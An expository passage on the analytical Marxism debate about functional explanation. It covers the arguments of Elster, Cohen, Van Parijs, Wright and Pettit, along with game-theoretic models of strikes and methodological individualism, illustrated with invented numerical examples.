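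Elster had noticed a related ambiguity in "short-term", which can mean effects that soon pass or one of two kinds of effect that both last. Van Parijs thought an author could remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. He also admitted that long delays are a problem for mechanisms that depend on learning. People have to recognise a benefit, at least dimly, before they can learn from it, and they are unlikely to recognise one that comes decades after its cause.

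### Wright on foresight and persistence

Elster treats intention and feedback as alternatives. If people set up an institution because they foresaw its benefits, their foresight explains it and a functional explanation adds nothing. Wright thought Elster overlooked the difference between how an institution begins and why it lasts.

In biology, a new trait comes from random mutation, and a separate process determines whether it persists. New institutions are rarely random, because people design them to get what they want. Wright joked that this makes us like gods to our institutions, but he added that an institution might still last because of its actual stabilising effects, whatever its designers intended.

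The difference between expected and actual effects matters here. In anticipatory choice, people adopt or drop a practice because of the effects they expect, before any loss has occurred. A decision to go to war is an example, since the war has had no effects when the leaders decide. Wright found it hard to see how anything other than anticipated effects could explain such a decision. But when a society has been militaristic for fifty years, its militarism has already had many effects, and some of them may have helped to keep it going.

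Wright applied the distinction to a regulatory policy that suits capitalists. On one description, powerful capitalists used their influence to get the policy because they expected to gain from it, then kept supporting it because they saw that it worked and believed it would continue to work. On the other, the policy exists because it helps to reproduce capitalism, and their beliefs and strategies are the mechanism. Elster would say that the first is the real explanation and the second adds nothing. Wright was not completely sure that Elster was right.

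He had good reason for doubt, because the first description already includes a feedback mechanism. The capitalists kept supporting the policy after seeing what it did. If it had cost them money, they would presumably have turned against it. Intention and feedback can therefore work together, since the capitalists' foresight explains why they introduced the policy and its actual effects help explain why it is still there.

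But the reply works only if we give up part of Elster's definition. The capitalists in the example intend the benefit and recognise where it comes from, so two of his conditions fail. Elster could answer that the policy persists through a series of intentional choices, each based on what people had learned so far. The disagreement is then partly about what to call the explanation, but whether support for the policy would change if its results did is a factual question. If capitalists would back the policy whatever it did to their profits, out of loyalty to a party or an economic doctrine, then its effects do not help to explain why it persists.

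The reply also depends on people being able to see what a policy does. Many things affect profits at once, and capitalists may credit a useless policy with a boom that would have happened anyway. The policy then lasts because of what they believe about its effects, not because of its actual effects. Wright showed how a functional explanation of a deliberately chosen policy could be true, but he did not claim to have shown that any particular policy persists in this way.

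Wright did suggest a way to investigate this. One of his students brought up Paul Willis's *Learning to Labour* (1977), a study of working-class boys in an English school who defied their teachers and ended up as unskilled or unemployed workers, which supplied employers with cheap labour. The student thought the boys' own goals explained their behaviour and the benefit to employers did not. Wright asked what would have happened if the behaviour had badly disrupted the labour market. If something would then have intervened to change it, the benefit to employers may be part of why the pattern persists, even though each boy has his own reasons. This is hard to answer from a single school, but one could compare places where such behaviour suits employers with places where it costs them a great deal, and see whether anyone in the latter manages to stop it.

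Elster also wrote, in *Making Sense of Marx*, that supplying the mechanism replaces the functional explanation with a non-functional one. Wright thought that this was wrong and that Elster had since backed away from it. Elster accepts functional explanations in biology, even though natural selection is an entirely causal process. The mechanism describes how an effect sustains its cause, so supplying it does not replace the functional explanation.

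### Van Parijs's defence

Van Parijs accepted the demand for a mechanism and argued that such mechanisms often exist in society. He had in mind reinforcement, in which an individual or group keeps a habit because its results are satisfying. Natural selection makes a trait more common by favouring the organisms or firms that have it. Reinforcement works inside a single organism or group, which can change its habits without dying or being replaced. Unlike natural selection, it therefore requires someone to register the link between the habit and its result, even if only vaguely and rarely.

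This last point might seem to conflict with Elster's condition that the beneficiaries do not recognise the link. Van Parijs answered that a few people may have noticed it at some time, while most are unaware of it most of the time. He had used this idea in an earlier book to explain patterns of language functionally. For example, a speaker can stop using wording that keeps causing misunderstanding without thinking about why the alternative is clearer.

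Elster had mentioned a related model, the absorbing Markov process, in a footnote. In this model, something moves between states with certain probabilities until it reaches one it is very unlikely to leave. Van Parijs connected this with reinforcement by supposing that people have a threshold of satisfaction. They leave their practices alone unless they fall below the threshold, in which case they try changes more or less blindly until things are tolerable again.

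A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that in any decade a society has a one in two chance of abandoning an intolerable arrangement and a one in a hundred chance of abandoning a tolerable one, and that each change takes it from one kind to the other. In the long run it spends about 98 per cent of its time under tolerable arrangements (0.5 divided by 0.51). If both chances are ten times smaller, the share is the same, but the society takes longer to reach it. Nobody has to compare all the possible arrangements or know which is best for this to happen.

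A functional explanation, however, requires more than something coming to rest. Waves will roll a stone with one broad, flat side about a beach until it lands on that side, where it will probably stay. Van Parijs thought it unreasonable to explain the stone's position by any function. He contrasted the stone with a baby who crawls off cold tiles and settles on a rug, where the baby's comfort seems to help explain its position. He suggested that the cases differ because past learning or natural selection has shaped how the baby responds to discomfort.

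Elster doubted that social adaptation could keep up with a changing social environment. Van Parijs replied that people change faster when things go badly because they feel the pressure, whereas biological mutation does not speed up under pressure. In any case, he said, a difference in speed is a matter of degree and cannot justify accepting functional explanation in biology while banning it from social science.

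Van Parijs's threshold model shares a weakness that Wright saw in a similar proposal. One of Wright's students suggested that people might keep up a habit, such as greeting the bus driver, simply because it does no harm. Wright worried that functional explanations this weak might explain nothing, since nearly every lasting habit is free of disastrous results. He thought it would help to say how people search for a new norm when the old one starts to cause trouble. Van Parijs likewise needs a way to tell that an arrangement is intolerable before people abandon it, because otherwise "intolerable" will just mean "abandoned".

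### When the habit belongs to a whole society

Reinforcement is most plausible when many people can try things out separately, as speakers of a language do. Van Parijs saw that this is much harder under Cohen's explanation of the relations of production, because a whole society would have to try several kinds of relations and compare how well each develops the productive forces. Societies that rarely change their relations of production make too few trials to find the best kind, but if they change them often, it is hard to maintain that the relations ever settle into a form that suits the forces.

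The threshold model avoids this problem, because a society can reject a bad arrangement without having found the best one. But the theory can then predict only that very bad relations of production will not last, not that the best ones will prevail. Van Parijs also doubted that slow technical progress would ever push people to look for an alternative to capitalism, and thought they were far more likely to react to overproduction and unemployment. So he proposed explaining relations of production by how well they avoid crises rather than by how much they develop the productive forces. This mechanism is more believable, but it supports a different theory from the one Cohen found in Marx.

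He regarded conflict as the most serious problem, because reinforcement requires some agreement about which results are satisfying. There may be such agreement about the shorter working day, which he thought benefited both sides in the long run, but not about replacing one mode of production with another, because the ruling class will lose by that change even in the long run. Cohen expected the rising class to attract enough allies to win, since so many people gain when production grows. Van Parijs answered that a transition between modes of production is nothing like a majority vote, because a large majority may want the change, see that it would benefit them, and still fail to bring it about.

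He offered one possible solution, based on people's sense of justice. Perhaps people come to see an economic system as unjust when it stops working well. The exploited would then become angrier and the exploiters less willing to defend their position, so the system would fall. To connect injustice with bad performance, he borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an arrangement is just only if the worst-off do better under it than under any alternative. A system that doesn't develop production or keeps falling into crisis may fail this test, because the worst-off could do better under another system.

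This gives the loop a path through what people believe and do, but it adds a large psychological claim, that people's sense of injustice follows the economy's performance closely enough to decide revolutions. Van Parijs offered this as a hypothesis, without historical evidence. He admitted that the conditions for a sound functional explanation in Marxism were worryingly strict, and thought it prudent for Marxists to put more effort into other approaches, including the game theory Elster recommended.

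Van Parijs also agreed with Elster, against Cohen, that one has to know the mechanism. He argued that the evidence Cohen would accept instead is never available, at least in fields where researchers cannot run experiments.

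## What can be known before the mechanism is found

Judging whether Van Parijs was right requires examining the cases where Cohen thought people had good evidence for a functional explanation without knowing the mechanism.

### Naturalists before Darwin

Long before anyone had a theory of natural selection, people could see how closely the features of living things match what they need to live. In a chapter of his 1978 book that Roemer reprints, Cohen argues that this match was close enough to support the hypothesis that animals have useful features because those features are useful. Darwin later explained how this could be. Lamarck's earlier explanation was wrong, but his mistake about the mechanism did not make it false that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly.

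Cohen's best example is pesticides. Farmers spray a chemical, and after a while the insects it used to kill can tolerate it. Someone who knows nothing of genetics or evolution, seeing this happen in one species after another, would naturally conclude that the insects develop resistance because it protects them, and he would be right. He could check this by finding out whether resistance appears before or only after spraying, and whether insects on unsprayed land have it too.

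Cohen points out that people often know what caused something without knowing how. A child knows that a match lit because she struck it, though she may not know that friction produces heat or that burning uses oxygen. But she can strike some matches and leave others alone, and historians can't run experiments like that. Cohen's social example is a country whose schools change in ways that suit its changing economy. He thinks it reasonable to say that the schools change because this helps the economy to develop, even if we know little about how. He concedes that historians may never have found a case of adaptation as clear as those in biology, but replies that their other explanations also rest on weaker evidence than natural scientists can demand. That is true, but one country is only one case, and a country that is getting richer might build more schools whether or not they helped its economy.

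If we don't know the mechanism, we also don't know who has to benefit from a feature for the benefit to explain it. A naturalist who believed that God designed the animals could suppose that some deer are slow for the sake of the wolves. Natural selection rules this out, since slow deer leave fewer young. The naturalist and Darwin could agree that useful features exist because they are useful and still disagree about which features these are. This gap is serious in Marxist theories of the state, where there is more than one possible beneficiary.

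### Why factories grew

Cohen's most detailed example is of factories that grew larger and so cut their costs. In his chapter in Roemer, he argues that if factories grow in the industries where growth would cut costs and stay small in the others, a plausible hypothesis is that they grow because growth cuts costs. We can hold this hypothesis before we know whether managers worked out the savings in advance.

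Industries where factories stay small are essential evidence. If factories had grown everywhere, even in trades where large ones cost more to run, cheap credit or a fashion for big buildings would explain the growth just as well.

If managers did not foresee the savings, small firms may simply have failed. Cohen imagines an industry in which nobody knows that larger factories are cheaper to run. Some firms expand anyway, because their owners enjoy the prestige, expansion eases tension between managers, or nobody is controlling growth. These firms have lower costs and take customers from the rest. To use invented numbers, suppose ten firms employ 500 people each and ninety employ 50 each, for an average of 95 workers per firm. If sixty of the small firms go bankrupt, the average rises to about 163, although no firm has hired anyone.

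We could not tell from the average size of firms whether foresight or failure had raised it, but a list of individual firms would help. If the same firms grew after their managers had studied costs, foresight is the likelier explanation, and if the small firms disappeared, failure is. The difference matters for prediction. A government that rescues small firms from bankruptcy would stop failures from raising the average, but managers who know about the savings could go on expanding. Someone who knows only that factories grow because growth cuts costs cannot predict the effect of the rescue.

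### Four ways for usefulness to have an effect

Foresight and failure are two of the four elaborations that Cohen describes. He calls an elaboration purposive when people bring something about because they see that it would be useful. His social example, taken from the historian Christopher Hill, is that English nobles and gentry rallied to defend the bishops in 1641 because they doubted that they could control the state without the church. Some had no special devotion to the Anglican God and said frankly that an established church kept people obedient.

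Cohen thought Marxists were too afraid that such explanations would make them sound like conspiracy theorists. Members of a ruling class meet in government, in business and at leisure, and they can reach a common policy without all meeting at once.

The failure of small firms is an example of a Darwinian elaboration, in which variations arise for reasons unrelated to their usefulness and some process then keeps the useful ones. Cohen finds traces of this in Marx's writing about ideas. People had thought of communism many times before the nineteenth century, but on Marx's view it became important only when it could help a working class to free itself. The thinkers who first proposed it did not have to foresee this use.

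In a Lamarckian elaboration, using a thing changes it. Lamarck believed that animals improve their equipment by using it, as if teeth grew sharper from chewing food that needs sharp teeth, and pass the improvements on to their young. Cohen suggests that doctrines can change in a similar way. A small shift of emphasis or a careless inference can give a whole set of ideas a new meaning without anyone planning the change or any rival doctrine dying out. This may partly explain why the content of liberalism has varied across times and places.

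The remaining elaboration is self-deception, which Cohen treats as a special case of the purposive kind. People respond to a benefit without fully admitting it to themselves. Cohen thought this was a realistic account of how people come to hold an ideology, though a fanciful one of why factories grow. For instance, a mill owner might sincerely believe that long hours keep his workers out of the tavern, without noticing that he began to believe it when orders picked up. If he stops believing it whenever trade is slack, he probably believed it because it was profitable.

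Several of these processes can operate together. Cohen describes landlords who borrowed from merchants as trade spread. Some could not repay and lost their land, and others, fearing the same fate, began to run their estates on capitalist lines. Factories might likewise grow under competition without anyone planning it, until managers notice the savings and start to expand deliberately. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, describes the general case, in which people recognise an institution's function only after it has arisen and then keep the institution for that reason.

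The four elaborations show that someone can offer a functional explanation without believing in a conspiracy or anything mysterious. They also suggest where to look for evidence, though they are not themselves evidence that any of these processes took place. A historian can search for letters in which people discuss the benefit, for competitors that failed, or for convictions that come and go with the interests they serve. Some of the writers Jackson surveys regard functional explanation as this sort of starting point. It becomes a causal explanation once someone has identified the causes, and until then it may be the best anyone can offer.

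### Common causes and pre-emption

In his essay in Roemer, Elster says that he had not done justice to the subtleties of Cohen's position and that "on the level of principle it is hard to fault it". His remaining objections are practical. Cohen relies on consequence laws, which are general statements that a thing comes about whenever it would have a certain effect. Such a law needs many cases to support it, but the rise of capitalism seems to be the only case of the law that is supposed to explain it. It is also hard to establish that an arrangement is the best one possible, and "beneficial" is too vague to test. Elster also thinks researchers will usually learn more by looking for a mechanism than by collecting further cases.

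Even a law supported by many cases can mislead, for example when a common cause produces both the practice and the conditions that make it useful. Elster's example draws on the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the subjects of ancient rulers accepted their position because people tend to adjust their wishes to what they can get. They did so where inequality was severe, which is also where their resignation was useful to the rulers, since under moderate inequality people would not have revolted anyway. It may therefore be true that people resign themselves whenever this would be useful to their rulers, but the usefulness does not explain the resignation, because severe inequality accounts for both. One could test for this by looking for a very unequal society whose rulers had so much force that they gained nothing from resignation. If their subjects resigned themselves all the same, the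 benefit to rulers elsewhere is probably a side effect.

The growth of factories and the savings from that growth could have a common cause too. Suppose twenty of forty towns get a railway. Factories in those towns can now sell to distant customers, which makes large factories cheaper to run than small ones. The railway company also owns the land around the stations and leases it only to firms that put up large buildings, because those firms will send more freight. Factories then grow only in the railway towns, where growth cuts their costs, but because of the leases they would have grown there even if it had saved them nothing.

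One can test this by finding cases where large savings and the leases do not occur together. Clock repairers gain little from size wherever they work, so if their workshops also grow in the railway towns, the leases are probably responsible. Large factories in a canal town might save as much without such leases. If factories grow there too, the savings probably have an effect of their own.

The other danger is pre-emption, in which a different cause acts before the usual one does. Suppose a manufacturer always merges his workshops when his accounts show that this would save money. One March, before he has looked at the accounts, a fire destroys one of his two workshops and he moves everybody into the other. The merger saves money, and he would have made it by the summer anyway, but he made it because of the fire.

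A survey of more manufacturers would not reveal this, because manufacturers do merge when it pays. One has to examine the particular case and notice that the fire came before the accounts. It would also help to find manufacturers who had fires in trades where merging does not pay. If they also moved everybody into the surviving workshop, a fire is enough to cause a merger without any prospect of savings. But nobody would think to check the date of the accounts without knowing that manufacturers consult their accounts before they merge, and this is already a small part of the mechanism.

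Elster himself shows how partial knowledge of a mechanism can help. He imagines a society in which able members of the exploited class rise into the exploiting class, which makes the regime prosper. Prosperity makes the regime seem legitimate, so people try to better themselves instead of rebelling, and it also creates openings for them. Both effects increase social mobility, which completes the loop. At first a researcher may know only that mobility occurs whenever it would make the regime prosper. She may then discover that prosperity creates legitimacy and openings, and that mobility occurs whenever it would lead to these. Her explanation is still functional, since she does not yet know how legitimacy leads back to mobility, but there is now less room for a common cause or for pre-emption.

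Elster had previously believed that one could improve a functional explanation only by supplying the actual feedback mechanism. He used this example to correct himself, calling the demand for the complete loop "excessively purist" in principle, though he still thought that looking for it was the only workable strategy in practice. His example supports a more gradual rule, under which a functional claim deserves more confidence with each link established.

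### Whether Cohen came to agree with Elster

Some readers at the time had the impression that Cohen, rather than Elster, had given way. In *Can Marxism be rescued?*, a 1987 review of Roemer's collection and two books by Elster, Ryan wrote, without giving a source, that Cohen still read Marx as offering functional explanations but "now agrees with Elster that such explanations are indefensible".

Cohen's published work does not support Ryan's claim. In a 1980 exchange of letters with Singer about Singer's review, Cohen referred doubters to an "extended defense" of functional explanation in his reply to Elster. His 1982 paper in *Inquiry* expressed doubts about biology but still defended consequence explanation. In a 1983 essay, which Roemer included in the collection Ryan was reviewing, Cohen wrote, "I defend functional explanation as an explanatory device".

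After Ryan's review, Cohen reprinted the same account of historical materialism and functional explanation in *History, Labour, and Freedom* (1988). Reprinting an old argument is weaker evidence of belief than making it again, so this does not settle what Cohen believed in later years. But he is unlikely to have reprinted it without comment if he had already decided that such explanations were indefensible.

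Ryan may have had in mind a concession Cohen made in his 1983 essay. Cohen wrote that nobody had given a good account of how the benefits of an economic structure or a legal system explain its existence, and he called his own answers "not very satisfactory". He regarded finding a good account as important future work. Elster would have agreed that this work was still to be done, but unlike Cohen, he took the lack of a mechanism as a reason to look for other explanations of the same events.

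### Pettit on resilience

Cohen and Elster were both asking why a practice exists. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, the philosopher Pettit (2000) proposes that a practice's function may instead explain its resilience, meaning its capacity to recover if something disturbs it. He grants that there is no sign of a selection mechanism behind most functional explanations in social science. But he distinguishes the question of what would happen if a practice came under threat from the questions of how it arose and what keeps it going from day to day.

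He illustrates the difference with a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing knocks the ball off course, so it never touches a post. The posts explain why the ball would return to its path if a gust of wind pushed it aside, but not why it started to roll straight or is rolling straight now.

Pettit's social example is golf clubs. Suppose that they spread only because people enjoy playing golf, and that no club has ever outcompeted another kind of institution. The clubs also give well-off members useful business and professional contacts. If fees rose steeply, members deciding whether to stay would notice what the contacts were worth to them, and those who left would find out what they had lost. Pettit calls this virtual selection, a process that has not operated so far but would begin to if the practice were in danger.

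This works only if someone would respond to the loss and could do something about it. Pettit applies the idea to peacemaking ceremonies, which anthropologists have explained by their effect on the feelings of hostile groups. If the ceremonies lapsed, people in conflict might miss them and revive them. He is much less sure about the claim that unequal rewards exist because they attract people to important but unpleasant jobs. If the inequality disappeared, everyone might notice these jobs going unfilled, but no individual could restore the old rewards. The explanation therefore depends on whether a government would restore them.

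Even then, the people involved need not see the function. In another of Pettit's examples, harsh criminal penalties calm public outrage. Reformers reduce the penalties because research shows that they do not work. Sooner or later somebody commits a shocking crime, the media report it, and politicians seeking re-election promise to be tough. The penalties go up again, although nobody set out to preserve a system for calming the public.

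Pettit suggests that Cohen's consequence laws could hold in this way, with each law stating that an institution is resilient because of its effect. This gives Cohen only part of what he wanted, because his laws concern what comes about, and he used them to explain why Protestantism arose when it did. Virtual selection could at most explain why Protestantism, once it existed, would have recovered from a setback. According to Pettit's earlier paper, *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996), virtual selection suits the older sociologists better, since the founders of functionalism may have been trying to explain resilience all along.

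Unlike Elster, Pettit does not require the mechanism ever to have operated. One still has to say what it is, because the claim that golf clubs would survive higher fees is only as well supported as the account of what members would do. Long survival by itself is poor evidence that a practice would withstand a challenge, since it may never have faced one.

The best evidence comes from a real disturbance. Pettit thinks that economic interest made slavery in the United States resilient up to the Civil War, even though slaveholders talked of religious duty, and he notes that opponents of slavery never caused more than a temporary crisis in those years. This shows that the institution could withstand a challenge. Showing that economic interest was the reason would also require finding out whether slavery gave way more easily where it was less profitable for slaveholders.

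Golf clubs would be easier to study. After a general rise in fees, one could compare clubs of working lawyers and bankers with clubs in retirement towns, where few members have any business to do. If both lost the same share of their members, business contacts do not explain why members stay. If a larger share of the lawyers and bankers stayed, one would still have to check that they were not just better able to pay.

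## Whether the mechanism must be stated in terms of individuals

Pettit explains why golf clubs would survive a rise in fees by describing what their members would notice and do. One could also explain it without mentioning what members notice or do: clubs that bring in business keep their membership up, while the others run out of money and close. Both versions describe a feedback mechanism, but only the one about members would fully satisfy Elster, who requires a mechanism that consists of the actions, beliefs and desires of individuals.

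An explanation can give a mechanism without mentioning individuals, as the version about clubs does. It can also describe individuals in detail and still lack a mechanism. For example, a historian could record everything a town's employers thought about its schools without showing that the schools' effects helped to keep them open.

### Elster's reasons

Mandel (1989), in *How To Make No Sense of Marx*, quotes Elster's definition of methodological individualism as the view that explanations of social phenomena need, in principle, involve only individuals. Such an explanation shows how something causes people to have certain beliefs and desires, how these lead them to act, and how their actions together produce the phenomenon.

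Elster called this view "trivially true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave no original argument for it beyond his criticism of functional explanations. He did return to Max Weber's idea that we understand an action by grasping the motive behind it. We can understand an apology this way but not a cough, and only individuals have motives.

Elster's criticism of Marxist explanations gives two more practical reasons. One is that a group's interest cannot do anything by itself. In his essay in Roemer, he discusses the Marxist explanation of why inventions tend to save labour when wages rise. Such inventions reduce the demand for workers and so hold wages down, which is in the interest of capital. But capital, he writes, is "not a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". It consists of many separate capitalists, and nobody has suggested that they decide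 together what kind of machine to invent.

The other reason is that the members of a group may have no incentive to do what would serve the group. Elster thought Marxists overlooked this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with their claim that capitalists maintain a "reserve army" of unemployed people to keep wages low. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 500 firms, and that hiring one more worker earns a firm £50 a week but raises wages enough to cost every firm £1. The firms together lose £450, but the firm that hires the worker is £49 better off. Each firm therefore has a reason to go on hiring, and the reserve army shrinks even though all the firms would gain from keeping it.

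Elster also argued that describing a causal chain in smaller steps makes it less likely that a common cause or pre-emption has misled us. This is a good reason to look for a mechanism, but it does not show that the steps must be individuals' actions. Someone who suspects that railway leases, rather than the savings from size, made factories grow could compare the date of each firm's lease with its monthly accounts. That would divide the chain into smaller steps without revealing what anybody believed.

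### The striking worker

Elster wanted Marxists to use game theory because it starts from what each person would gain or lose. His best-known case is the strike. Marx wrote that trade unions, without knowing it, were becoming centres of organisation for the working class, which would need them to overthrow capitalism. Elster thought that Marx, who believed communism was inevitable, treated anything necessary for it as already explained. But this doesn't explain why a worker would strike when he could stay at work and still get the higher wage the strikers win.

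Suppose that a strike will win everyone £5 a week, that taking part costs a worker the equivalent of £2 a week, and that one worker's absence will not make the strike fail. The figures in the middle column of the table follow from these assumptions. The right-hand column adds the assumption that a worker who doesn't take part feels bad about letting his workmates down, and would pay £3 a week to avoid that feeling.

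| Outcome for one worker | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone strikes | 3 (second best) | 3 (best) |
| He works while the others strike | 5 (best) | 2 (second best) |
| Nobody strikes | 0 (third) | 0 (third) |
| He strikes alone | −2 (worst) | −2 (worst) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a worker does better by working whatever the others do. If they strike, he gets 5 by working and 3 by striking; if they work, he gets 0 by working and −2 by striking. If everyone is in his position, nobody strikes, although they would all prefer a general strike to none. Promising him that the others will strike would not help, because he gets his highest payoff by working while they strike.

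In the assurance game, a worker does best by doing what the others do. There are two stable outcomes, a general strike and no strike, and everyone prefers the strike. Elster predicts that the workers will strike if they know one another's preferences. A mass meeting could therefore bring about a strike in this game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The order of the two worst outcomes also matters. A worker who would rather strike alone than see nobody strike, and would rather join a general strike than sit it out, will strike whatever the others do.

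Pickets and social pressure can explain why workers join strikes today, but in Elster's view they cannot explain how unions first formed. He considers three other explanations. Workers who keep meeting the same dilemma may cooperate out of long-term self-interest, because others can retaliate against anyone who lets them down. Working together may make them care about one another, and this solidarity turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Or they may be less than fully rational. Elster finds solidarity more realistic for the early working class, though he notes that repetition can also explain why selfish capitalists cooperate. One could distinguish solidarity from long-term self-interest by looking at groups that know when they will part. If workers still support each other on the last day, the hope of future cooperation cannot be the reason.

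Without evidence of this kind, a theorist can pick the assurance game whenever there was a strike and the prisoner's dilemma whenever there was none. Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) raises a related objection, that showing someone had a motive for an action does not show that the motive caused it. For example, a man may prefer a general strike to all the alternatives and still have walked out only because his brother did.

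Methodological individualism does not require game theory either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Elster did not separate the two sharply enough, and that one can explain social phenomena by individuals' actions without assuming that people choose actions only as efficient means to their ends. Elster's own discussion of labour-saving inventions gives an example. A firm would have a special reason to look for such inventions if it expected wages to keep rising. But if all the other firms look for them too, wages will stop rising and the search will not have been worth the cost. Each firm therefore wants to do the opposite of the rest, and Elster concludes that rational choice cannot explain what they do. He suggests other causes, such as firms concentrating on saving labour because it has recently become more expensive and so attracts their attention.

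### Cohen on battles and wars

Cohen wrote that Elster had persuaded him that game theory was "supremely relevant" to some Marxist concerns, but he denied that it could replace, or even supplement, functional explanation at the centre of historical materialism. In his essay in Roemer's collection, he says that game theory helps to explain the strategies and changing fortunes of class struggle, including particular battles, but not why one class wins in the end. As Cohen reads Marx, the class that comes to rule does so because it is the one best able to develop the productive forces at the time.

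He quotes Marx's remark that if workers overthrew the bourgeoisie before material conditions made this necessary, their victory would be only temporary. Game theory might explain how such an uprising succeeded, by showing why enough workers trusted each other to join it. The level of the productive forces is supposed to explain why the victory would not last.

Cohen is right that these are different questions, and answering one may leave the other open. But a temporary victory ends because people do something to end it. If the members of the class best suited to rule each prefer to stay at home while others fight, that class may lose every struggle and so never prevail. Cohen's central claim therefore depends on the kind of problem that game theory describes. He admitted as much when he wrote that it was not fully satisfying to say that class struggle adjusts the relations of production to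 the forces, and that one still had to ask what activates the new class and "What ensures its victory?"

In the introduction to the 2000 edition of his book, which Spectre quotes, Cohen commits himself to explaining large-scale phenomena by their small parts and says that "behaviors of individuals are where the action is". But he thought one could accept a functional explanation before finding such an account.

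### Types and particular events

Levine and Wright, together with the philosopher Elliott Sober, accepted that social events consist of what individuals do but denied that this makes methodological individualism true. Their argument depends on the difference between a particular event and a type of event. Suppose a bakery fails because its customers have gone to a cheaper shop and the bank manager has refused the owner another loan. This failure consists entirely of what these people did. Another firm fails because its founder dies and her children quarrel, and a third because a clerk has been stealing. All three events belong to the type "failure of a firm", but they have no single pattern of beliefs and desires in common.

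A property is multiply realisable if different underlying features can produce it. Biological fitness is an example, because a long neck may make a giraffe fit and a sticky tongue may do the same for a frog. Water, by contrast, is always H2O, so chemists can say in terms of molecules what all samples of it have in common. Levine, Sober and Wright thought that social types are usually more like fitness than water. If so, we learn something from a generalisation such as "firms whose costs stay above their rivals' tend to fail" that we would not learn from a description of each owner's troubles.

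They distinguished their position from two extremes. Atomists hold that only what goes on inside each person explains anything, so relations between people explain nothing. Radical holists hold that individuals' actions do not affect social wholes at all. Few people defend either, but critics of Elster sometimes argue only against atomism. Mandel points out that former members of the SS still loved their children and obeyed orders after the war, but no longer murdered people. He says their circumstances had changed, while as individuals they had not. This is a good objection to explaining the murders by each man's character. But the circumstances included other people's orders and threats, which an individualist can also cite. Mandel himself agrees with Elster that capital has no logic apart from the human beings involved.

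Nichter (2004), one of Wright's students, raised a more serious objection in *Interrogations #5*. He argued that a type may be reducible to a very long list of alternatives. "Failure of a firm" might then mean that the customers left and the bank refused a loan, or that the heirs quarrelled, and so on. Wright replied that he could not see what it would mean to replace a simple claim about fitness with a practically infinite list. Nichter was willing to "bet a kidney" that no such list exists for fitness, profitability or the unemployment rate, but he thought only research could settle this. Levine, Sober and Wright had already said that whether a given type can be reduced is an empirical question.

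The list would in any case be a poor substitute, because someone who compiled it from past failures could not use it to predict that a firm with high costs will fail in some new way. Philosophers still disagree about how much this argument from multiple realisability proves. Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Why the social sciences are irreducible*, agrees that they are irreducible but considers the argument unsound. Guala, in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, notes that reduction to mechanisms is less vulnerable to the argument than the classic kind, which derives the laws of one science from those of another.

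Guala's point limits what Levine, Sober and Wright can claim against Elster. We can find out how this bakery failed, or describe the few ways in which bakeries usually fail, without defining failure in terms of beliefs and desires. Their argument defeats the claim that social scientists could in principle do without social concepts, but not the demand for a mechanism. They agreed that it was important to look for what they called microfoundations, accounts of how individuals produce a large-scale pattern. Wright told his students that this search can help to explain anomalies. For instance, if some high-cost firms survive for decades, one can find out who keeps lending to them.

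The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes the view that we cannot do without explanations that refer to social wholes from the view that such explanations do not always need microfoundations at the level of individuals. One can accept the first view and still hold that these explanations always need microfoundations.

An explanation can be informative without describing why individuals act as they do. In the 1990s, violent crime fell sharply in the United States. New York and San Francisco policed their streets very differently and had similar falls, which counts against policing as the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which researchers trace the whole fall to a smaller number of young men in the population. They would have learned something important without knowing why any young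 man commits a crime. However, attending only to totals can mislead. If equal numbers of people lose and find religious faith each year, the share of believers stays the same, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that people seldom change their minds.

### Whether mechanisms count against functional explanation

Elster used his view of mechanisms to argue against functional explanation, while Cohen defended it by appeal to laws. The philosopher Justin Schwartz argued that Elster's view provides the better defence of functional explanation. He thought Cohen's reliance on laws could not give an adequate account of it.

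The railway towns show why this is plausible. The consequence law appeared to hold there, but the leases caused the factories' growth. If we knew instead that savings let some firms cut their prices and take customers from the rest, we would know that the savings themselves had an effect. A functional explanation that describes such a loop is causal, and Elster's standards give no reason to reject it.

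Schwartz also answered Elster's complaint that functional explanation requires strange collective subjects, such as a "capital" that pursues its own ends. He argued that this follows only if methodological individualism denies that social phenomena exist, which he considered an implausible reading. A firm exists even though it consists of people, buildings and contracts, so we can say that it lost customers without supposing that it has a mind.

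A 1986 paper in *Inquiry* responding to *Making Sense of Marx* went further. It accepted that the functional explanations Elster had found in Marx were defective, but rejected his attempt to turn their defects into an objection in principle. It also accused him of caricaturing the claims about purpose in Marx's philosophy of history. The charge about functional explanation is fair to some of what Elster wrote. In 1982 he declared that functional analysis "has no place in the social sciences", as quoted in the blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster*. The charge is less fair to his essay in Roemer, where he found Cohen's position hard to fault in principle and objected mainly to how Marxists used such explanations in practice.

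### Firms and other organisations as units

Despite these arguments, it is still reasonable to demand a mechanism, at least as the evidence most likely to expose a false functional explanation. The demand that the mechanism consist of individuals' actions is too strong. An explanation may refer to firms, unions or states, but it must not require the people in them to do things they have no reason or no power to do. The claim about the reserve army fails this test because it requires each firm to turn away workers it could profitably hire.

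Elster sometimes treated firms as units. When he suggested that firms save labour because it has recently become more expensive, he attributed to firms the beliefs and attention that individualists attribute only to people. He also warned against taking this too far, because a firm's or union's decision may result from bargaining among its members and so may not be what any rational person would have chosen. For example, the sales department may want more products and the factory fewer, and the firm may end up with a range that suits neither.

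It is therefore risky to explain what a firm does by what would be best for it. But a firm can go bankrupt whether or not it behaves like a single rational person, and its accounts, debts and habits of work can outlast any particular employee. *Relations Between Micro and Macro Levels*, a 2009 blog post, reports the philosopher Jack Vromen's view that a firm's routines are mechanisms linking what goes into the firm to how it behaves and performs. On this view, people's actions are parts of a routine, not responses to a separate force. If a bank checks every loan twice, the checking consists of what its clerks do. It can still be true that the double checking saved the bank from bad debts, and that it would have done so with different clerks.

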